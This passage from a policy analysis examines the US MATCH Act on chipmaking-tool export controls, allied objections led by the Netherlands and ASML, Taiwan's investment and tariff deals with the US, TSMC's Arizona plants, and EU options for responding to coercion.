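The automatic extension changes the choice an ally faces. In the earlier example, the second supplier refused to join the embargo because refusing preserved its sales. Under the MATCH Act, its companies would lose those sales whether or not its government aligned with the US rules, provided the United States can enforce them. Aligning would at least let the government keep control of licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that writing the consequence into statute makes it a "credible commitment".

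The Senate text is less automatic. Before extending controls to an ally's exports, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with that country and that further delay would materially harm American national security. The text also states that an agreement, helped by "positive incentives", is the best path to alignment. An administration that wanted to avoid a clash with the Dutch would have more room to do so under the Senate version, although ChinaTalk considers the two bills identical in substance. Under the House bill, officials would assess what incentives might persuade allies, but the bill provides no money for those incentives.

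Baumgartner softened the bill before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and officials more discretion.

| Provision | House bill, 2 April 2026 | Committee substitute, 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
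| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible date for allies | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| Licences for listed tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial, which allows exceptions |
| Servicing in covered factories | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |

The substitute no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but still covers any of their plants that make advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that it also drops a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures. The original bill compared Chinese tools with the market leader's on the date of enactment. The substitute removes that date, so a tool could come off the list if China catches up.

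Other changes reflect the fairness argument. Officials may not use the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied companies. The substitute also does not direct officials to impose controls on American companies that allies do not match in practice. It requires them to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out the companies' obligations and the penalties, which would make it hard for a company to claim it did not know the rules.

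### From committee to the defence law

The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. In June Baumgartner proposed adding it to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the limits of 240 and 60 days, but requires officials to consult allies when they draw up the list. It also lets officials send Congress their certifications in confidence, which could spare an ally public embarrassment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators prepared the following month to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to their own defence bill. American Compass describes that version of the MATCH Act as stronger than the one the House committee passed.

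On 12 November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the act as part of the defence law. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister said his government was trying to stop it (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). On 4 December Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include all three chip bills in the defence law. Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders.

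The bills had changed little in the negotiations, according to Eastland's sources, but the MATCH Act no longer bans servicing outright. ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months to align, which is closer to the committee's 240 days than to the original 150. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the deadlines could still differ. Congress must also pass the defence law, as it has every year for half a century.

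### The cost in goodwill

Compelling allies may make them less willing to help the United States in other ways. CNAS accepts this and calls the diplomatic harm "real but justified". It argues that these relationships have already survived major shocks, including sweeping tariffs, and one more firm action is unlikely to break them. It expects growing demand for AI chips, and for factories to make them, to partly offset lost sales to China. It answers the objection that controls will speed up China's own toolmaking by arguing that Chinese engineers already learn from the foreign machines they buy and from the people who service them.

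ChinaTalk is more ambivalent about the act but also argues that critics overstate the damage to alliances. The demand would follow years of negotiation, unlike the Reagan administration's sudden order in 1982 to halt work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe. It would threaten particular companies' sales, not the security of their home countries. The Netherlands and Japan have also tacitly accepted American use of the foreign direct product rule to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries.

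These replies make a sudden rupture look unlikely. They are less relevant to a gradual loss of trust, which appears to be the greater danger, judging by the models of economic coercion. For example, a content threshold of zero gives allied toolmakers a reason to look for replacements for every American part.

Supporters also argue that a statute could remove one source of allied resentment. CNAS reports that allies were largely willing to tighten their controls, but now see Congress proposing bans while the administration seems open to business with China. An act of Congress would bind future presidents, so allies could be more confident that Washington would not trade the controls away after they had given up their own sales. But ChinaTalk warns that an administration could still enforce the act loosely.

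CNAS attaches a condition to its support. It thinks Washington cannot expect real cooperation from allied toolmakers that give up Chinese revenue while American chip companies sell freely to China. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two chip bills being considered alongside the MATCH Act, would partly meet this condition. According to Eastland, it would bar Nvidia and its competitors for at least 18 months from selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October.

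## The view that allies should pay more for the protection they receive

The MATCH Act would make allies give up sales. The Trump administration also wants them to help pay for tasks that now fall largely on the United States, above all deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It wants Taiwan to spend more on its own forces. It also wants Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean money to build up American industry, so that more of the world's advanced chips are made in the United States.

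### The case for charging

Donald Trump put this view bluntly in July 2024, when he told Bloomberg Businessweek that Taiwan had taken America's chip business and ought to pay for its defence. He compared the United States to an insurance company. TSMC, whose factories American forces help to protect, made a profit of about $23.7 billion on revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). But TSMC's biggest customers include Nvidia and Apple, so American shareholders also profit from those factories.

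Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argues on strategic grounds that American forces cannot be strong everywhere at once, so the countries nearest the danger must do more for themselves. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, he said that Taiwan should spend about 10% of its national income on defence.

The case for moving factories to the United States rests on American weakness in manufacturing. In the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (January 2026), Trump accepted a finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of those it needs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* on the Taiwan deal says the American share of world chip fabrication fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, and attributes the decline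 to foreign industrial policies. On that account, allies who build in Arizona are returning some of the production the United States lost. The Stimson Center describes the same history as a division of labour that suited both sides, in which American firms chose to focus on design and left production to Taiwan.

### What Taiwan promised and what it received

The two sides signed an investment memorandum on 15 January 2026. Under it, companies are to invest $250 billion, and the Taiwanese government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. The often-quoted total of $500 billion overstates what Taiwan will pay, because the guarantees cost the government money only if borrowers default, and the companies will own what they build.

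In return, the United States agreed to cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%, and to soften any future tariff on chips for companies that build American plants. Under the Department of Commerce's formula, a company that is building a plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip duty, and it pays a reduced rate on imports above that quota. Once the plant is finished, the company may import 1.5 times the plant's capacity without paying the duty.

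Suppose a company builds a plant in the United States that can make 100,000 wafers a year. It can import 250,000 wafers a year duty-free during construction, and 150,000 afterwards. Its total duty-free supply to American customers stays at 250,000, but the American plant now makes 40% of it, which matches the administration's target for the domestic share of advanced chips. To sell more in the United States without paying full duty, the company has to build more capacity there.

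A wider trade agreement followed in February. According to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan will remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers. It also plans to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil, $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines, and $25.2 billion of power and other equipment between 2025 and 2029. The gas could make Taiwan less dependent on the Gulf, but the aircraft do nothing to protect a chokepoint, so that part of the payment is ordinary trade policy.

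Taiwan's legislature still had to review the agreement. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia warned in *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* that the legislature's opposition majority could delay it because of worries about "hollowing-out", the loss of industry to other countries.

The legal basis for the American side of the bargain changed almost at once. In February the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Taiwan had negotiated to lower. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* reports that on 25 November the Trade Representative proposed replacements under a different law, at 15% for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. According to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, the rate could rise to 25% for Taiwan and South Korea, and 20% for Japan and the EU, if American officials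 decide that they are not keeping their commitments. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that the tariffs would spare chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment. The administration can still use them to press a chipmaking country by taxing its other exports.

### A chip tariff that mostly does not exist yet

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump used it in January 2026 to put a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and products containing them. The duty doesn't apply to chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, public bodies or most consumer and industrial uses. It falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States without adding to its technology industry.

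Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports is now on the table*, reports that the data-centre exemption spared almost all of the $143.2 billion of processing units imported into the United States in the first half of 2026 from the duty. A 25% charge on all of them would have come to nearly $36 billion, and American cloud companies would have had to pay most of it or pass it on. The exemption suggests that the administration knows how much a full tariff would hurt the American AI industry.

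A second phase is supposed to bring broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in January that companies that did not build in the United States would probably face 100% tariffs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026). In September he repeated the principle but described the coming policy as "targeted" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). A review of the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). The broader tariffs had still not appeared by 26 November, when The Straits Times published *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

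So Taiwan has made promises in exchange for favourable treatment under a tariff whose rate and start date nobody knows. Its vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, asked in June that the two governments settle the quotas and the list of exemptions before any such tariff began. Otherwise, she said, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). Her position is reasonable, since Taiwan has already made its commitments. The uncertainty helps the United States, because a company that cannot predict the tariff may build a plant there as insurance.

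### Pledges and money spent

Japan and South Korea have made large pledges too. Japan promised $550 billion in 2025. The American president chooses the projects, and the two countries split the proceeds equally until Japan has recovered its outlay, after which 90% goes to the United States. South Korea promised $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding. It obtained a limit of $20 billion a year on the rest, partly to protect its currency, and a promise that its chips would face terms no worse than those of any comparable chip exporter, which in practice means Taiwan.

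Japan's pledge is about an eighth of its annual output and South Korea's is almost a fifth, but little of the money has an obvious connection with chips. The first Japanese project is a $33 billion gas power station in Ohio, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact sheets*. It could power data centres, but it wouldn't replace any lost production of photoresist or memory.

TSMC's pledge is the most concrete, and it shows how much a company can announce before it spends the money. The company announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona in 2020. Its plans had grown to $65 billion before it added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the last increase to the January deal. When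 an analyst asked about the timetable, chief executive C.C. Wei said it would depend on the market, according to the transcript of the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on its plants worldwide in 2026. Even if it spent that much each year in Arizona alone, it would need more than four years to reach $265 billion. On 4 December Trump broke ground on a new part of the site and gave the total as $365 billion, but TSMC said it was still $265 billion. *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, adds that many of the investments the White House advertises are smaller than claimed or lack important details.

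Other Taiwanese companies have promised much less so far. In September they planned to add $20 billion to an earlier $35 billion, mostly in chips, their supply chains and AI servers, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026).

Trump credits his tariffs for TSMC's decision to build in Arizona. The Biden administration can also claim some credit, since it awarded the company up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. But TSMC first announced the project before Biden took office, and it attributes the latest increase in investment to strong demand from American customers. Tariffs, subsidies and demand probably all mattered, but the share due to tariffs is hard to estimate because the AI boom began to fill TSMC's factories at the same time. The company is also looking at sites in Texas, which it might well be doing without any tariff threat.

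### How much production has moved

TSMC's first Arizona plant has been making chips in volume since late 2024, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The plant uses the N4 process, from the generation before 3-nanometre. The second plant's building is complete, and workers are installing the machines, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase as Company Advances $265 Billion US Investment Pledge*. Observer reports that volume production there is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. The full plan is for ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre.

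The first plant took more than four years from announcement to volume production. At the same pace, the plants that TSMC announced in July 2026 would open in about 2030 or 2031, well after Trump's term ends in January 2029. That makes the administration's 40% goal look very ambitious, even with help from Intel and Samsung, which also have advanced plants in the United States. Taiwan's government called a 40% shift of chip capacity "impossible" in February, according to a headline that the Stimson Center cites. But the two sides may have meant different things by 40%. Meeting 40% of American demand at home would take much less than moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity.

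In longer-term forecasts, the United States has a substantial minority of advanced chip production. In 2024 Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association expected it to have 28% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips by 2032, up from none in 2022. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. Both estimates may be too low, because they predate the latest $100 billion, or too high, if the companies do not finish what they have announced.

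TSMC is still building mostly in Taiwan. Of the nearly 20 plants it has in development, 13 are there and five or six are overseas. The American share can therefore grow slowly even if American output grows fast.

Packaging matters as much as fabrication, because a blockade of Taiwan would still stop the finished product if an Arizona factory has to send its wafers there to have processors and memory joined together. The two packaging plants would end that dependence, but neither is open yet.

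### What relocation costs

Leading-edge plants are expensive anywhere. Building and equipping one for 2-nanometre chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs in $100 billion Arizona expansion*. An American plant costs more because of higher construction costs and wages, fewer suppliers and smaller scale. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that her company paid 5% to 20% more for chips from Arizona than for the same chips from Taiwan.

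In July, TSMC expected its new overseas plants to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. By October, it put the effect for 2026 at nearly 2 points, according to *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (吳, 2026). On third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, 2 points is about $0.9 billion a quarter, and 3 to 4 points would be $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. These figures include the plants in Japan and Germany as well as Arizona.

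A company with a gross margin of 66% can afford this, but the cost might be much harder to bear if demand for AI chips fell. Its pledge has no schedule, so it could then slow down.

Governments have used subsidies as well as threats to get such plants. The main programmes differ in kind, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Programme | Size | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| United States, CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | $39 billion for manufacturing, plus a tax credit of 25%, later raised to 35% | TSMC's first Arizona plant in production, the second due in 2027 |
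| EU, Chips Act (2023) | €43 billion of planned public and private money | TSMC joint venture in Germany for car and industrial chips; Intel cancelled a much more advanced German plant |
| Japan, plan of 2024 | At least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030 | One TSMC plant in production and a 3-nanometre plant planned; state backing for Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry |
| South Korea, package of 2025 | ₩33 trillion (about $23 billion), much of it in loans, besides tax credits | Supports Samsung and SK hynix, which already led in memory |

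Europe's results fall furthest short of its ambitions. It aimed for 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors noted in 2025 that the European Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. The money was spread among national governments, and the most important project was lost when one company withdrew. Japan did better by paying a large part of the cost of a few plants and getting the first one built quickly. South Korea mostly paid to keep an industry it already had.

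These programmes complicate the claim that allies do not pay for spare capacity. A 3-nanometre plant in Japan would give all of TSMC's customers, including American ones, another source if Taiwan's factories stopped. It would do less for American jobs than a plant in the United States and would be closer to a war in Asia. Yet the Trade Representative counts government financial support among the unfair practices that justify the proposed tariffs on Japan, South Korea and the EU. So an ally can pay for spare capacity at home and face an American tariff partly because it subsidises its industry.

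### Taiwan's defence budget

Taiwan planned to spend NT$949.5 billion on defence in 2026, or 3.3% of its expected national income by NATO's method of counting. President Lai Ching-te has promised 5% by 2030, close to the target that NATO's members set in 2025. In November 2025 he also proposed an eight-year special budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $40 billion, for air defences, missiles and other weapons. The opposition parties, which control the legislature, at first kept the special budget off the agenda.

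Colby's demand for 10% of national income would have come to nearly NT$2.9 trillion in 2026, almost as much as the central government's entire planned budget of about NT$3 trillion. Rapid growth makes any such target harder to meet. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the economy to grow by more than 12% in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *美232半導體關稅？* A defence budget that was expected to be 3.3% of national income when the government drew it up will therefore be a smaller share, even if it isn't cut.

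More money would not bring more protection straight away. In 2025 Taiwan was still waiting for about $20 billion of American weapons it had ordered, so part of the shortfall in its defences comes from American production.

Defence spending and factory investment also conflict politically. Lai has to persuade voters to pay for weapons to keep the Americans committed, while the Americans also ask for the industry that many voters believe already secures that commitment.

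### Does moving factories weaken the silicon shield?

The suspicion that factories abroad weaken the silicon shield has become an issue in Taiwanese party politics. In March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou, of the opposition Kuomintang, accused the government of selling TSMC to Trump as a protection fee. Some Americans have given the Taiwanese reason to worry. Vivek Ramaswamy, then a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, said in 2023 that the United States should defend Taiwan until Americans no longer depended on the island's chips, which he hoped to achieve by 2028, and that its commitment would change after that.

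Cheng rejects this reading of the January deal, which she calls an extension of Taiwan's industry abroad rather than a relocation. She hopes that Taiwan and the United States will together lead a supply chain for democracies. The Stimson Center, though concerned about lost Taiwanese trust, points out that more than 300 companies in Taiwan cover all of production, from design to testing, and that such a cluster is very hard to copy. American companies will need the island for most of their supply for years.

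Lutnick reversed the shield argument in September 2025, when he proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half the chips for the American market. He asked how the United States would get the chips it needed to defend Taiwan if Taiwan made almost all of them, and argued that making half at home would allow it to act.

Which side is right depends partly on what would happen to the factories in a war. Suppose Taiwan's chips are worth 10 to the United States, and all its other reasons for and against fighting cancel out. If the United States stood aside and China took the island intact, Beijing might keep selling chips in exchange for political concessions, and the United States might lose 4 of the 10. If the United States fought, it might lose 8, because the factories would probably stop for lack of power, parts or engineers, even if no missile hit them. Dependence on Taiwan would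 then be a reason not to fight, since fighting would lose 4 more than standing aside. American plants that replaced half the supply would reduce that difference to 2, which supports Lutnick.

But Beijing might cut the United States off completely. The United States would then lose all 10 by standing aside and still lose 8 by fighting, so dependence would favour fighting by 2. The same American plants would reduce that margin to 1, as the Taiwanese fear. In either case, dependence gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war, since it would lose heavily whether it fought or stood aside. A second source weakens that reason, so although it makes the United States harder to blackmail in a crisis, it may also make it less eager to pay for deterrence beforehand.

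The shield has probably never been the main reason for American support. In 1979, eight years before TSMC existed, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons. The Trump administration's December 2025 National Security Strategy mentions chips as one reason the island matters, but puts more weight on its position between Northeast and Southeast Asia, which factories in Arizona do not change. Still, a president who thinks of protection as insurance may judge its value differently from the officials who write his strategy, so the Taiwanese have some reason to keep chip production at home.

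Taiwan's government does try to keep the newest chipmaking technology at home. In 2025 Taiwanese officials described a rule known as N-2, under which a chipmaker's overseas plants must stay two generations behind its best technology in Taiwan. The rule's strictness depends on how officials count generations. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to start on the next full generation, A14, in 2028. Its later Arizona plants are for chips of 2 nanometres "and below", but the company has not set a firm schedule for them. Under a strict reading of N-2, TSMC could not make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona until Taiwan had a successor to A14. Arizona would then be a second source for most American needs, but not for the newest processors, which AI companies want most.

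## The view that each country should decide for the firms on its own territory

Taiwan's N-2 rule is one example of a government deciding what its own chip companies may send abroad. The Dutch government claims the same right over ASML, and the European Commission and several other EU governments support it. The Dutch government rejects the MATCH Act's provision letting American officials control ASML's exports themselves if they find Dutch rules too weak. It does not object to export controls in general. It already requires licences for immersion DUV machines, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

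### The case for national control

Export control is part of security policy, because refusing a sale can provoke a powerful country. Countries that host chokepoint firms argue that the government whose people will suffer the consequences should decide. When the Netherlands intervened in 2025 at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China's response disrupted supplies so widely that Honda plants in Mexico shut down, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

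China has since issued a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. It also plans to list foreign organisations that help carry out such laws, the Dutch trade minister told parliament (Sjoerdsma, 2026). A company like ASML could therefore face American penalties for ignoring the MATCH Act and Chinese penalties for obeying it. The company would be somewhat safer if the Dutch government refused to license the same sale, because it would only be obeying the law of its own country.

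The holder state also bears the lost sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That estimate probably includes sales of new machines, because 14–15% of 2025 revenue is €4.6–4.9 billion, more than half of what ASML earned worldwide from servicing and upgrades. China's share of ASML's revenue is falling even without the act. ASML expects it to be about 20% in 2026, down from 27% (CSIS) or 33% (IO+) in 2025.

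The third argument is that case-by-case licensing preserves leverage over China. Dutch officials consider the customer, the intended use and the risk that someone will divert the product, and they can refuse the next application even if they approved the last. China therefore always risks losing access to these products if it retaliates, whereas a permanent ban would already have taken that access away. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that Chinese factories' yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. If so, threatening to withhold maintenance now gives the Dutch more leverage than threatening to block new sales.

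The latest reported version of the MATCH Act would keep this leverage but transfer it from the Dutch government to the American one, which might trade it for something of no use to the Dutch. The American commentator amuseonx notes in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* that Trump agreed in 2025 to suspend for a year a rule extending American restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies.

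Leverage has value only if China believes that the Dutch might use it, and meanwhile every machine that ASML services keeps making chips. China's dependence may not last, either. Prime Minister Rob Jetten argues that restricting ASML's market too much will "only spur innovation in China", according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. But in December 2025, four months before the bill appeared, China told its chip factories to buy at least half their equipment at home. Chinese lithography makers meet only about 1% of the country's needs, so the factories still have strong reasons to prefer ASML while they can get its machines.

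### What the Dutch told Washington, and what they discussed in Beijing

On 12 May, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma gave the fullest account of the Dutch position in answers to a member of parliament, published as Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026). He wrote that the Netherlands shares its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but that the cabinet opposed the bill's reach into other countries because each country is responsible for its own export law. He called Dutch policy "surgical" and wrote that, under EU law, it treats all countries alike and judges each application on its merits. He added that export control is not an export ban. The government had already raised its objections with Congress and the administration.

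In June he repeated them in person to Howard Lutnick and to lawmakers. According to The Standard, he said that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable. The remaining disagreement was over selling and servicing some less advanced equipment. On the same trip he signed the declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. His signing makes it easier to believe that the Dutch object to compulsion more than to cooperation.

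The Dutch government's language sharpened in November, as the bill moved towards inclusion in the defence law. The government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do". Jetten said he would raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. His cabinet also wanted Congress to detach the act from the defence law, because it saw no chance of Congress rejecting the defence law itself (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*). In early December the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion (Omroep Brabant, *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*). The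 cabinet sent its own letter.

The Dutch will also ask Washington not to apply the act even if it passes, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian technology site CNews. After EU trade ministers spoke to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on 30 November, Sjoerdsma said that implementing the act was "a choice that the administration can make" (The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*). How much choice it has depends on the final text. Under the Senate version, officials could decline to certify that diplomacy has failed, but the House version gives them much less discretion.

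So far the administration has given the Dutch little reason for hope. It told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea and the administration had not wanted it, according to a senior European official cited in Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. The White House typically lobbies for its last changes while the two chambers reconcile their defence bills, as Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, and that stage is now over.

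The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing on 25 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026) reaffirms the importance of the two countries' consultations on export control and of staying in touch about semiconductor technology, but it doesn't promise to approve any sale. Wang asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies and a constructive Dutch role in relations between China and the EU, according to ABC Color's *China pide a La Haya un entorno "justo" para empresas chinas* (2026).

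The visit points to a weakness in the Dutch argument. Other countries have reason to lobby and threaten a government that can decide for itself, and both great powers now do this to the Dutch. If American law left them no choice, Dutch ministers could at least tell Beijing that the decision was not theirs. They evidently value the power to decide more than this protection.

### What the law of each holder state allows

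The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Two CSIS papers disagree about whether the Dutch and Japanese governments can control goods that are not on those lists. *New Momentum, Old Problems* states that neither can, while the earlier CSIS survey of allied law finds that both can.

Some national governments already have the legal power to control exports that no international list covers. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets a member state ban the export of unlisted goods, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 48 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the cabinet require licences for goods whose export could undermine international peace and security, whether or not they are on an international list. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan used these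 powers to control chipmaking tools that the Wassenaar Arrangement did not cover, without having to pass new statutes.

In September 2024 the Dutch government went further and brought two of ASML's older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, under its own licensing rules. ASML had until then needed American licences to send them to certain Chinese factories, and it began applying to the Dutch government instead, according to amuseonx's account of the company's announcement. A state that holds a chokepoint can therefore regain control of licensing by tightening its own law, provided that the United States then stops requiring its own licence.

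*New Momentum* is more persuasive about the MATCH Act's other demands. The Dutch could refuse every Chinese application for an immersion machine, but CSIS's survey finds that allies control services only when they support weapons of mass destruction. The Netherlands might need new legislation to ban repair visits to an ordinary chip factory or sales of uncontrolled goods to SMIC. The table, based mainly on the survey, compares the powers of the five holder states.

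| Holder state | Goods outside the international lists | Restrictions on named customers |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Article 9 of the EU regulation, used for chipmaking tools in 2023 and 2024 | Only through sanctions |
| Germany | The same EU power | Only through sanctions |
| Japan | The 1949 trade act, used for 23 types of tool in 2023 | Only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
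| South Korea | Can add goods; a separate law restricts transfers of industrial technology | Possible, but narrower than the American power |
| Taiwan | Can add goods; some limits apply to China as a whole | Possible, but narrower than the American power; used against Huawei and SMIC since 2025 |

### Why the other holder states have different worries

Germany is exposed indirectly, because Zeiss and Trumpf, a German company that makes lasers for ASML's light sources, lose business when ASML does. Their products generally go to the Netherlands without an export licence because the EU is a single market, and the Dutch then decide where the finished machine may go. Germany therefore has little say even if each country decides for its own firms. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at the meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip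 export control bill* (2026). Zeiss warned that the act would put a disproportionate burden on European companies.

Japan's position is closest to the Dutch one, since Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon all sell to China. But Japan shares control of etching and deposition tools with the United States, so its decisions matter less. According to *New Momentum*, both Japan and the Netherlands restricted their toolmakers discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. A public American deadline would make discretion harder.

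South Korea worries more about factories than about tools. Samsung and SK hynix both make memory chips in China, and they depend on one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines for those plants. The MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned plants, so it threatens the two companies less than a decision not to renew the waivers would. The act might even help them, because their Chinese competitors CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML, and *New Momentum* expects a cutoff to raise memory prices that are already very high. South Korea has faced a bargain like the MATCH Act's on HBM since December 2024, when the United States extended its controls to Korean exports and said it might exempt them if Seoul adopted equivalent rules.

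Taiwan has the least to gain from defying Washington, because it depends on American forces for its survival and sells few chipmaking tools. It regards China as a direct threat and already restricts its citizens and companies from helping the Chinese chip industry. It disagrees with the United States mainly about tariffs and where TSMC's newest technology should be located. Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, while Taiwan has endorsed it without signing.

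### How the European Union could respond

One of the EU's two laws for such disputes, the Blocking Statute, forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists. The EU adopted it in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Libya and Iran, and updated it in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. To use it here, the European Commission would add the MATCH Act to the list. ASML would then need the Commission's permission to comply with the act, and it could sue in European courts to recover losses from those who caused them. European courts would also refuse to enforce American judgments based on the act.

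But the United States can punish ASML without any European court, for example by stopping shipments of light sources from San Diego. ASML would have to break either American or European law, so the EU's blocking statute could hurt the company it is supposed to protect. Many large European companies left Iran after 2018 despite the statute, because they could not risk losing access to the American market. The Commission can exempt a company that would suffer serious damage, but an exemption for ASML would defeat the purpose of listing the act.

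The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, puts pressure on the foreign government instead. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy, which fairly describes the MATCH Act. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The Council, which represents the member governments, then has eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether the measure amounts to coercion, so no single government can veto the finding. If negotiations fail, the EU can impose tariffs, restrict exports, or limit American companies' access to public contracts, services markets and investment. The first two stages alone could take more than six months, so the EU would have to start almost at once to have a response ready when the allies' reported eight months ran out.

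Using it would hurt Europe too. Tariffs would raise European buyers' costs, and the United States, which is already proposing new tariffs on the EU, could retaliate. *New Momentum* mentions European fears that Washington might also withhold weapons and intelligence. The strongest measure would be withholding ASML's machines, which American chipmakers cannot replace, but ASML would then lose good customers to protect its sales to China. Jetten would not say whether he would use ASML's position in this way, only that "we must be prepared for everything", according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

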